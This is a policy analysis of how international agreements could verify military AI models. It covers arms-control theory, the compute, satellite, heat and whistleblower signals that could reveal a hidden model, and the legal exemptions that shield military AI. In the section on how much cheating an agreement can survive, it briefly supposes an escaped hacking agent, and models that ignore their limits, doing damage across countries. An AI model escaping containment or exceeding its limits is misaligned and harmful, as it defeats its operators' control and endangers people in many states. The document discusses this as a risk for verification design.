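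Real negotiators rarely know these numbers, so they have to judge how much doubt they can accept. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither side derived its number from scientific measurements. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

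Several proposals for AI would lower *S*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors have less to see. Belfield would send inspectors only to the largest clusters of chips, where they might check randomly chosen chips for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a facility that handles secret data could use guarantee processors to prove that it was not training powerful models.

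### Why some technologies are easier to control

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe propose two variables to explain the difference. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it depends partly on the cost of each additional unit.

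When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need closer access to catch cheating. When the technology has many uses, that access reveals more about what else it is used for. A technology with both traits therefore requires inspections that reveal too much for states to allow. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

They tested the idea on 24 weapons technologies. Since some changed over time, this gave them 29 cases:

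| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with varied forms of monitoring |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology, early long-range rockets | Some agreements, often with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements that states monitor from outside or with limited inspections |
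| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites | Almost no agreements |

The paper rates 23 cases as strong support for its own theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The exception in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Nuclear technology shows why the number of uses matters. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so outsiders cannot judge its purpose without inspecting it. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military and civilian activity, so inspectors learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

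Space weapons, by contrast, became harder to limit by treaty. When countries agreed in 1967 not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, the United States thought it could use its own intelligence to tell a weapon from a scientific satellite. In the 1970s both superpowers developed spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Satellites also became important to conventional forces and to businesses. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans had no good way to prove it wasn't one.

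The two theories give different reasons why limits on long-range missiles failed in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the fact that missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. Soviet missiles and space rockets had shared boosters and launch sites, but later the missiles went into underground silos while the space rockets grew larger and stayed above ground. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better detection tools might also make limits on AI workable, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, military and civilian AI may first have to become easier to tell apart.

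Two technologies in the dataset have the same ratings but very different results, which suggests caution about both variables. Vaynman and Volpe rate modern biotechnology and chemical technology as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it. The chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, while the biological weapons treaty has none. Being in the dead zone makes an agreement less likely but does not rule one out.

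### Where frontier models fall

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect that attempts to control its military uses will face insurmountable problems. This is a forecast, because AI is not among their 29 cases, which exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons. In an appendix, they rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, but warn that including such cases would exaggerate the theory's success. States have never had much to gain by limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence for the theory.

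Military frontier models look hard to distinguish from other frontier models on most of the theory's criteria. Their weights look much the same, developers train both kinds in largely the same way, and armed forces can put a commercial model to military use within months. Only deployment clearly differs, and outsiders cannot see into a classified network. Researchers are trying to work out what a model does by studying its internal parts, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods are not mature enough to produce evidence all experts would accept.

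Models are also highly integrated across the defence sector. The Pentagon has its own agreements with AI companies, and several defence contractors have partnerships with frontier developers. Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Training a frontier model is very expensive but copying one costs almost nothing, which encourages armed forces to use the same model for many tasks. An evaluator who finds a weakness in that model may have found a weakness that affects all of those tasks.

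A model trained on secret weapons data differs from the commercial one, so *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes too far when it calls civilian and military AI "completely inseparable", which would make it impossible to limit military AI alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that negotiators could limit military models by limiting such data. They add that small AI systems may be enough for narrow military tasks, so rules for frontier models would not cover them.

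The placement also depends on what an agreement measures. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power and cooling, all of which leave physical traces. War on the Rocks therefore places the computers behind frontier models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to see. But the same cluster may serve companies, spies and soldiers, so monitoring it can reveal how fast a state could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

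Negotiators could also require tests of every frontier model, whoever uses it, so that no one has to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar idea for the interwar years, when states could not easily tell military from civilian vehicles. A ban on making any motorised vehicles would have solved the problem but done enormous damage to the economy. Testing does far less harm than a ban because the owner keeps the model. Evaluators would still need to know whether a state had declared all its models, but not what each one was for. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, this would ease the detection problem but leave the disclosure problem, since the tests would still examine models that armed forces use.

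Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed making military AI easier to recognise. Their chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls for a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety procedures for military systems. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. These distinguishing features would help evaluators classify the models a state shows them. But a state is unlikely to add them to a model it wants to hide, and an honest state that used them would reveal which of its systems were military.

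The two authors earlier advised regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. For example, a rule could forbid states from letting an AI agent enter another country's networks. Applying this rule doesn't require inspecting a model, but other states can respond only after an intrusion.

### How concealment damages an agreement

Concealment can do harm before anyone discovers it, by making other states too confident. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is hiding a model. If inspections that would find such a model 40 percent of the time find nothing, that chance falls only to about 20 percent. But ministers who hear that their rival passed every test may treat the risk as zero and delay their own defences, whereas without an agreement they might have prepared for the worst.

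The honest state also exposes more than the cheat, because it opens all its models to testing while the cheat shows only the ones it can spare. In the worked example, with *S* = 20 and *m* = 0.4, the honest state loses 8 units by being honest, in return for an agreement worth 10. If a hidden model on the other side would destroy the whole benefit, the honest state should leave once it puts the chance of cheating above 20 percent. If a clean inspection lowered its suspicion from 30 to about 20 percent, it would have almost no reason to prefer staying over leaving, or the reverse.

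Critics of arms control think democracies stay in agreements too long. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, claims that the US government often keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and avoids confronting them to protect the process (NIPP, 2026). The claim is sweeping, but the behaviour it describes would weaken deterrence. If a state expected to lose only 4 units after discovery instead of 14, it would gain from hiding a model as long as the chance of detection was below 0.6. States with *S* = 20 accept a detection chance of no more than 0.5, so an agreement that could otherwise have worked would fail.

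Suspicion can lead even honest states to cheat. A government that doubts its rival's declarations might train an undeclared model of its own as insurance. If the rival finds out, it will see the model as a violation and may hide more of its own work. Both states could go on testing their declared models while their armed forces relied on undeclared ones. A less damaging form of insurance is to keep spare chips and trained staff ready so that the state can respond quickly if the agreement collapses.

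Governments may hedge even if nobody has hidden anything. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can matter more than its actual abilities. An agreement that produces no trustworthy information does little to calm fears of a rival's lead, and discovering a lie could make those fears worse.

Discovery may also end the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states then act as they would have without one. B arms if it can, and A may attack or arm in response. But the honest state cannot take back what its rival learned during earlier tests, so it enters the renewed competition more exposed than if it had never signed.

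A cheating state can also leave the agreement before it is caught. It might expel the evaluators, claim a military exemption and begin the forbidden work openly. Other states could respond at once, but they would no longer be able to learn more about its systems through testing. Coe and Vaynman find that this option is attractive mainly when inspectors' access would make an attack easier.

A government that discovers a hidden model may keep quiet because announcing it could reveal a spy or discourage other members from complying. The evidence might also be ambiguous, for instance if the other state says the model is only a retrained version of one it declared. War on the Rocks points out that finding a forbidden training run gives no useful warning if the owner has already copied the finished model. It proposes graduated responses, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access, which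 would let states punish a violation without abandoning the agreement.

### How much cheating an agreement can survive

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an agreement can work without perfect monitoring if cheating is unattractive and its effects are small enough for other states to respond in time. They note that one secret nuclear weapon matters far more under a ban, when no other state has any, than under a limit of a hundred, when every state already has that many. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran opened reactors and enrichment plants to inspection but not military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend the deal by arguing that Iran might have rejected anything more intrusive and that incomplete monitoring could still be enough.

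Hidden models might likewise add little when a state's declared models are already very capable. In the worked example, suppose a hidden model removed only a quarter of the agreement's value instead of all of it. With exposure costs of 8, the honest state would do better to stay unless it thought the chance of cheating was above 80 percent.

Whether real models are like this depends partly on how long an AI lead lasts. If rivals usually catch up within months, both sides may value early warning more than concealment. War on the Rocks discusses the opposite case, in which a large enough lead becomes permanent. The leading state would then have little reason to accept monitoring, and its rival could not safely overlook even one hidden model.

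To help decide between these possibilities, a government could run the same tasks on a commercial model and on its own military variant with all its data and tools. If the success rate rose from 50 to 55 percent, a rival's hidden variant would probably matter little, but a rise from 5 to 60 percent would be alarming. Governments could also measure how long rivals take to match a new ability, and use military exercises to see whether the side with the better model wins more often. A model that plans faster may not help much if an army is short of trucks and fuel. The number of copies a state could run on its hidden computers would also matter.

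These measures concern military advantage, but a hidden model can be dangerous without giving its owner an advantage. An escaped hacking agent, for example, could do damage in several countries even if other states have better models. An agreement meant to preserve a balance of power could tolerate a few hidden models of ordinary ability, but one meant to prevent accidents might not. To decide whether to tolerate them, its members would need to know how often such models ignore their limits and how well their owners can contain them.

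## Whether a hidden military model can be found

The chance that inspectors find a hidden military model depends on how the state obtained it. The state could train a new model from scratch, adapt one it has already declared, or copy a declared model and run the copy in secret. Training from scratch requires a large industrial site, adaptation requires a fairly small one, and copying requires little more than a disk.

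### How much computing a secret model needs

Suppose a state wants to train a frontier model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Each of its chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses only 40 percent of this speed. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

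The state therefore needs about 160,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses about 225 megawatts (MW), the output of a small power station.

If the state instead uses 1 percent of that compute to adapt a declared model, it needs about 1,600 chips and a little over 2 MW of power. A copy needs no training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and two AI servers with a total of 16 chips have enough memory to run it.

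The assumed chip is close to Nvidia's H100, which is several years old but which researchers still use as a unit for comparing chips. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so a state that had them would need less power for the same work. The power figure may be somewhat high. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) allow about 1 kilowatt per H100 in *How to Catch a GPU*, which would reduce the large site to 160 MW and the small one to 1.6 MW.

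The size of the training run makes more difference. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. The run in the example is thus almost eight times as large as GPT-5's. A state that would settle for a weaker model, or could wait longer for a strong one, would need a much smaller site:

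| Secret project | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | 160,000 | 225 MW |
| The same model, trained over two years | 20,000 | 28 MW |
| New model with GPT-5's compute, in 90 days | 21,000 | 30 MW |
| New model with GPT-4's compute, in 90 days | 6,800 | 9.5 MW |
| Variant of a declared model, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days | 1,600 | 2.2 MW |
| Two servers running a copy | 16 | 0.02 MW |

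The 1 percent for adaptation is an assumption. Training a model further on a ministry's secret documents could take far less, while training it in hacking or planning by trial and error, over millions of attempts, could take far more.

### Counting the chips

Hidden military models need chips that few companies can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. One reason is that several sites can train a model together, so a search that finds no large secret building is only weak evidence that no hidden model exists.

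According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Because so few companies are involved, inspectors there could record every new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. After that, the chip's response times to servers in known places could show roughly where it is. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

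Finding the chips that companies and governments already own is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The large run in the example would need only about a sixth of that million. The adaptation would need one in every 12,600 of the world's chips, and no realistic count could be that accurate. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites that house 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

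Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute and four times what the large run requires. Indictments and investigative reporting support nearly 300,000, and the rest of the median estimate allows for undetected smuggling.

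A single smuggled shipment could supply enough chips for an adaptation project. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s for a customer in China (CNAS, 2025). Chinese sellers told reporters they use foreign shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys.

These smugglers were evading American controls, so the Chinese government may know where many of the chips are. It could declare them if it joined an agreement. But American officials could not check the declaration against Nvidia's sales records, because those records would not show the real buyers.

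China also makes its own chips. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) find that American sales of the H200 help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but do not seem to change China's drive to replace foreign technology. As Chinese factories supply more of the country's chips, foreign sales records will cover a smaller share of them, and an outside count will depend more on access to those factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. A known factory could still misreport its output. For example, a factory that made 500,000 chips a year could divert 1,600 to the army and report those as scrapped because of defects.

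### Satellites, heat and electricity

Inspectors who cannot account for every chip can look for the buildings that hold the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use results from an automated classifier that searches satellite images for data centres. It found all the sites in its sample with more than 10 MW of power and missed all four below that level. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

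Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10 MW data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs tall cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. At 1 MW, a data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

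The 225 MW site would therefore stand out, while the 2 MW site would look much like other commercial buildings. An adaptation project's site would exceed 10 MW only if the project used more than about 4 percent of the large run's compute in 90 days.

Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. A state that spread the large run over two years would need only 20,000 chips, well within that range, but it would have to keep the secret for eight times as long.

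Heat is harder to disguise than a building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an underground site drawing 225 MW would still have to release nearly all of it as heat. If the operators released that heat into a river, a thermal camera might detect the warming. But they could disguise 2 MW of heat by releasing it through the ventilation of a factory that is already hot.

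Electricity records could reveal a site whose demand stays high day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and certain factories also use power this way. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some using as much as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first estimate is probably an undercount because information on China is incomplete. Inspectors might be able to check the sites above 10 MW one by one, but could hardly do so for all those above 0.1 MW. They would also need honest records from the electricity company, and a military base with its own generators would not appear in them.

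Rahman agrees that nobody could hide a frontier-scale data centre, but worries that a state could divide the training among many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough. A site with 16 chips would use about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images or to an electricity company.

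He simulated such projects with a two-year time limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the compute of the adaptation in the example, needed 34 groups of 16 chips and about $31 million of hardware. A run using GPT-5's compute needed 2,880 groups and $2.3 billion. Because dividing the work so finely is inefficient, the larger run would produce a model only about as good as one trained normally with 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-4 used.

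Adapting a model might be more practical, since Rahman expects later stages of training to be easier to distribute than the first. But a frontier model might be too large to train in the memory of 16 chips. Actual decentralised training also lags far behind his simulations. The largest successful run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

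### Military bases and shared data centres

A military base provides an innocent explanation for a large guarded building, and satellite images can show where a command centre is but not what is in its basement. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing might hide a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He acknowledges that his review was preliminary and that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would try to conceal such evidence if the programme existed. If he is right about that, the lack of evidence cannot settle whether the programme exists.

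An inspector inside the building could quickly recognise thousands of AI chips and their cooling equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes international warrants to search properties, files and computers. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each search. This requirement might prevent a rival from searching a base on a pretext, but a government could still refuse to open its command centre.

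Inspectors could learn something about a base without entering it, for example by measuring the electricity and cooling water it receives. A supply of 225 MW would be hard to explain as lighting and heating for barracks. But a base with workshops, radars and a hospital might use an extra 2 MW without attracting attention.

A state could also put its secret project in a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers how a host might keep unreported chips in secret rooms or, during an inspection, move them to areas that inspectors will not revisit. Inspectors could compare the building with its plans, install cameras and search whatever leaves the site.

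If companies and armed forces share a data centre, the state may not need to hide any chips. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the adaptation project would use 1.6 percent of them for three months. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, and the operator could list the work as an ordinary customer's. To detect the project, inspectors would have to account for more than 98.4 percent of the chips' time. Even this would not help if the army trained its variant in small batches at several sites.

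A secret copy is even harder to find. It could run on chips the state had declared for another purpose, and starting it would take hours rather than months. It becomes easier to find only if the armed forces use it heavily. A few planners could share two servers, but an army running thousands of AI agents at once would need many more.

### People who know about the project

Small projects are most likely to be discovered through someone who knows about them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, and put more weight on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. States could start using these methods sooner than most technical ones because they need no new devices. But it is unclear how well they would work, since that depends on how many people are involved in the secret, how loyal they are and how well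 they lie. *Mechanisms to Verify* is more optimistic and predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews will work.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, those figures fall to 39 and 2 percent. Military units choose people for their loyalty and punish leaks, so the lower figures may be closer to the truth. A few trusted engineers could adapt an existing model, while a new frontier model requires researchers, builders, electricians and suppliers.

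People outside a hidden project may also notice it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* includes contractors and local residents among possible whistleblowers and calls for countries to cooperate in protecting them across borders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes anonymous reporting channels and interviews with researchers and people close to them. Financial investigators could look for unusual hiring or chip rentals. The paper also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as organisers of a secret project to catch people willing to join. World leaders would declare taking part in such a project a serious offence, even on a superior's orders.

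A government that runs the secret project itself could undermine most of these measures. It could choose who gives interviews, coach their answers and threaten their families. It could also argue that its officers cannot speak freely without revealing other military secrets. An informant would then have to contact a foreign government, at great personal risk.

Thousands of officers might use a hidden model through a military assistant without knowing which model it is or what their government told inspectors. Only the people who obtain the weights, install them and prepare the official declaration would know enough to report a violation.

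States can also monitor one another from outside with their own satellites, signals interception and other tools, known as national technical means. Intercepted messages might reveal an order to leave a model out of a declaration, and a hacker inside a military network might find the model itself. These methods could detect even a copy that needed no new chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without their cooperation. Public sources don't show how well this would work, and a careful state would keep its hidden model off networks that foreigners can reach.

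Several weak methods may have a much better chance of finding a hidden model when used together. If a whistleblower programme, interviews and foreign intelligence each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a secret variant, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 27 percent. That is slightly below the 30 percent that would deter hiding in the worked example of exposure and detection. The combined chance may be lower if the methods are not independent, since a unit that can keep secrets from its own colleagues can probably also keep them from spies.

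### What a small secret project could achieve

The most hopeful estimates come from Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to put almost all their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. The group estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox say in a podcast about the plan that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

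The AI Futures Project also estimated, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The estimate assumes that China hides its chips competently, that the United States carries out the plan competently, and that American officials never obtain unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later, according to the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median is so large because the scenario takes place in the late 2020s, when the world has many more chips.

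Astral Codex Ten reports that the group concluded a secret military project using the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, while the two governments would be developing AI openly with far more compute. On this view, a secret project large enough to win would be hard to hide.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that unapproved training runs would be extremely difficult to conceal from inspectors who worked alongside staff and could question them. This is plausible for the companies and data centres where the inspectors work, but they would not have this access on a military base they could not enter.

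These estimates concern a race to build AI far more powerful than today's. A state can build a useful military model with far fewer chips. The 1.5 million chips in the median estimate could train nine models of the size in the example at once, and 1,600 chips are about 0.1 percent of that total. An army might want only a military variant of the best commercial model. None of the published estimates gives the chance of finding such a variant or how long it would take.

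The Pentagon's reliance on commercial developers suggests that the models armies are most likely to want are also the easiest to hide. This seriously weakens any agreement meant to show what a rival's armed forces can do.

Testers know part of what a variant or copy of a declared model can do, because they have already measured the original. They could learn more by testing how much the declared model improves with further training. For instance, the host might train it to hack for three months on 1,600 chips, and the testers could measure the result without seeing the weights. This would give them an estimate of what a small secret project could add, though it would leave out any benefit from classified data and from training methods the host kept secret.

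## What exemptions, secrecy laws and disclosure rules allow

Hiding a military model breaks an agreement only if the agreement requires the state to report it. Existing AI rules rarely require this because most exempt armed forces, and secrecy laws then forbid officials to reveal what the rules exempt. The rules are harder to apply to commercial models sold to both civilians and armed forces.

The law of war does little to open military AI models to outside testing. Parties to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but they do not have to publish the review or let anyone else examine the weapon. China and Britain are parties to the protocol, but the United States is not.

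### The European Union's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to companies as well as ministries. It also covers systems that are not sold or operated in the EU, if their output is used there only for those purposes. A French commander could therefore use the output of an American planning system without making that system subject to the Act.

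The scope of the exemption depends on the word "exclusively". Under the explanatory passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, the Act covers a system that its provider offers for both civilian and military purposes. It does not cover military use of that system, or of a civilian system that an army adopts, with or without changes. A military system later used for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, comes under the Act.

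The Act's rules for general-purpose models are separate from its rules for AI systems. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to sell it in the EU must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, document it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also demand access to the model to run its own tests. It may share confidential findings with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement with it.

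Article 2(3) excludes military "systems" and does not mention models. Read literally, it would not exempt a model that a company sold only to a European defence ministry. But the same paragraph preserves each member state's powers over national security, and Article 346 of the EU's founding treaty lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A ministry would therefore have a strong legal argument for refusing the Commission access to its model.

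However, invoking national security doesn't necessarily exempt governments from EU law. The EU's highest court has held that some duties on private companies, such as storing telephone data for intelligence services, remain subject to EU law. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, a future ruling could bring the AI Act's exclusion into line with those judgments. It also notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act covers. For example, a model that searches for terrorists could serve either purpose.

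### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day. Article 3 contains three exemptions. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they may choose to. The convention does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also does not cover matters of national defence.

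Activities under the national security exemption must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions (European Commission, 2025), but this condition gives foreign testers no way to check whether they do. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the exemption as a blanket one that applies to any type of entity, so it can cover a company's work as well as a ministry's.

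The convention regulates activities, so it can cover some uses of a dual-use model and not others. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with it, the convention still applies to dual-use systems to the extent that they are intended for purposes other than national security. A hospital's use of a model stays covered even if an intelligence service uses the same weights. However, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. The convention also does not require any party to give foreign evaluators access to a model.

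In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The panel reviews existing research and cannot demand access to a model. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and armies, the panel can discuss its risks to hospitals but not how the armies use it. It is less clear what the panel could do if a military hacking agent escaped and damaged a hospital, because a military system would have caused civilian harm.

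The dialogue first met in July 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published days earlier, argued that shared risks require some global monitoring and information exchange, and that neither can work without the United States and its AI companies.

### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark that measures the hacking abilities of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

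Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. This period ends when the partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. Companies may decline to take part, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Outsiders cannot tell which models the process covers, because the threshold is also classified. The framework for how companies take part is unclassified, but an official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

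People who attended the briefings have described parts of the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't make clear what counts as either. Reviewers must keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release, so government testers may never receive earlier versions. It was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

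The secrecy has critics on both left and right. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request, arguing that final agency decisions of this kind are public records. Mitchell (2026) reports both responses in *SCOOP*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, so the biggest companies know rules that their smaller competitors do not.

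The companies' other commitments are also voluntary. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), signatories of the White House accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Nothing in the published milestones requires a company to tell other countries if its auditor finds a fault that matters to them.

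### Models that anyone can download

The August framework excludes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and states that it does not restrict such models after release. Mitchell reported that officials told companies they might add these models later. Fortune (2026) points out that the framework therefore excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

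In *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026), independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends the exemption. He argues that users can retrain an open model and connect it to tools in thousands of ways, so a government test of the original could be out of date within days and give a false impression of safety. He would instead test the systems people run, with their tools and network access.

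Publishing a model's weights also lets foreign governments test it without anyone's permission, which makes open models the easiest to evaluate. In 2025, the US center at NIST downloaded DeepSeek's models and evaluated them. Armies can download open models too, and the military variants may be the hardest to trace because the developer has no list of customers that an inspector could check.

### What American officials may not reveal

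Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the basic US rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it, if it belongs to a listed category such as weapon systems or intelligence methods, and if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They may not classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment.

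Under these rules, a company's commercial weights are not normally classified, however capable the model is. But officials would probably treat the weights of a military variant trained on secret documents as secret, because material that incorporates classified information takes on its classification, and a model can sometimes repeat its training text. An employee who gave those weights to a foreign evaluator without permission could go to prison.

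American policy allows officials to share classified military information with another government if the United States benefits and the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States would. Britain can meet those conditions for many secrets, but China could hardly meet them for a military model. A testing agreement with China would therefore need either a presidential exception or a confidential test that released nothing classified. A separate, stricter law treats nuclear weapons data as secret from the moment anyone creates it, so even a commercial model's answers to an evaluator's questions could cause legal trouble.

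Three days after the June order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for defence and intelligence agencies. White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the public text, promised a classified annex within 90 days. The memorandum allows agencies to customise commercial models or build their own, and directs them to start sharing these models with one another over several secure networks. It also calls for standard test methods, which officials will publish only "where appropriate".

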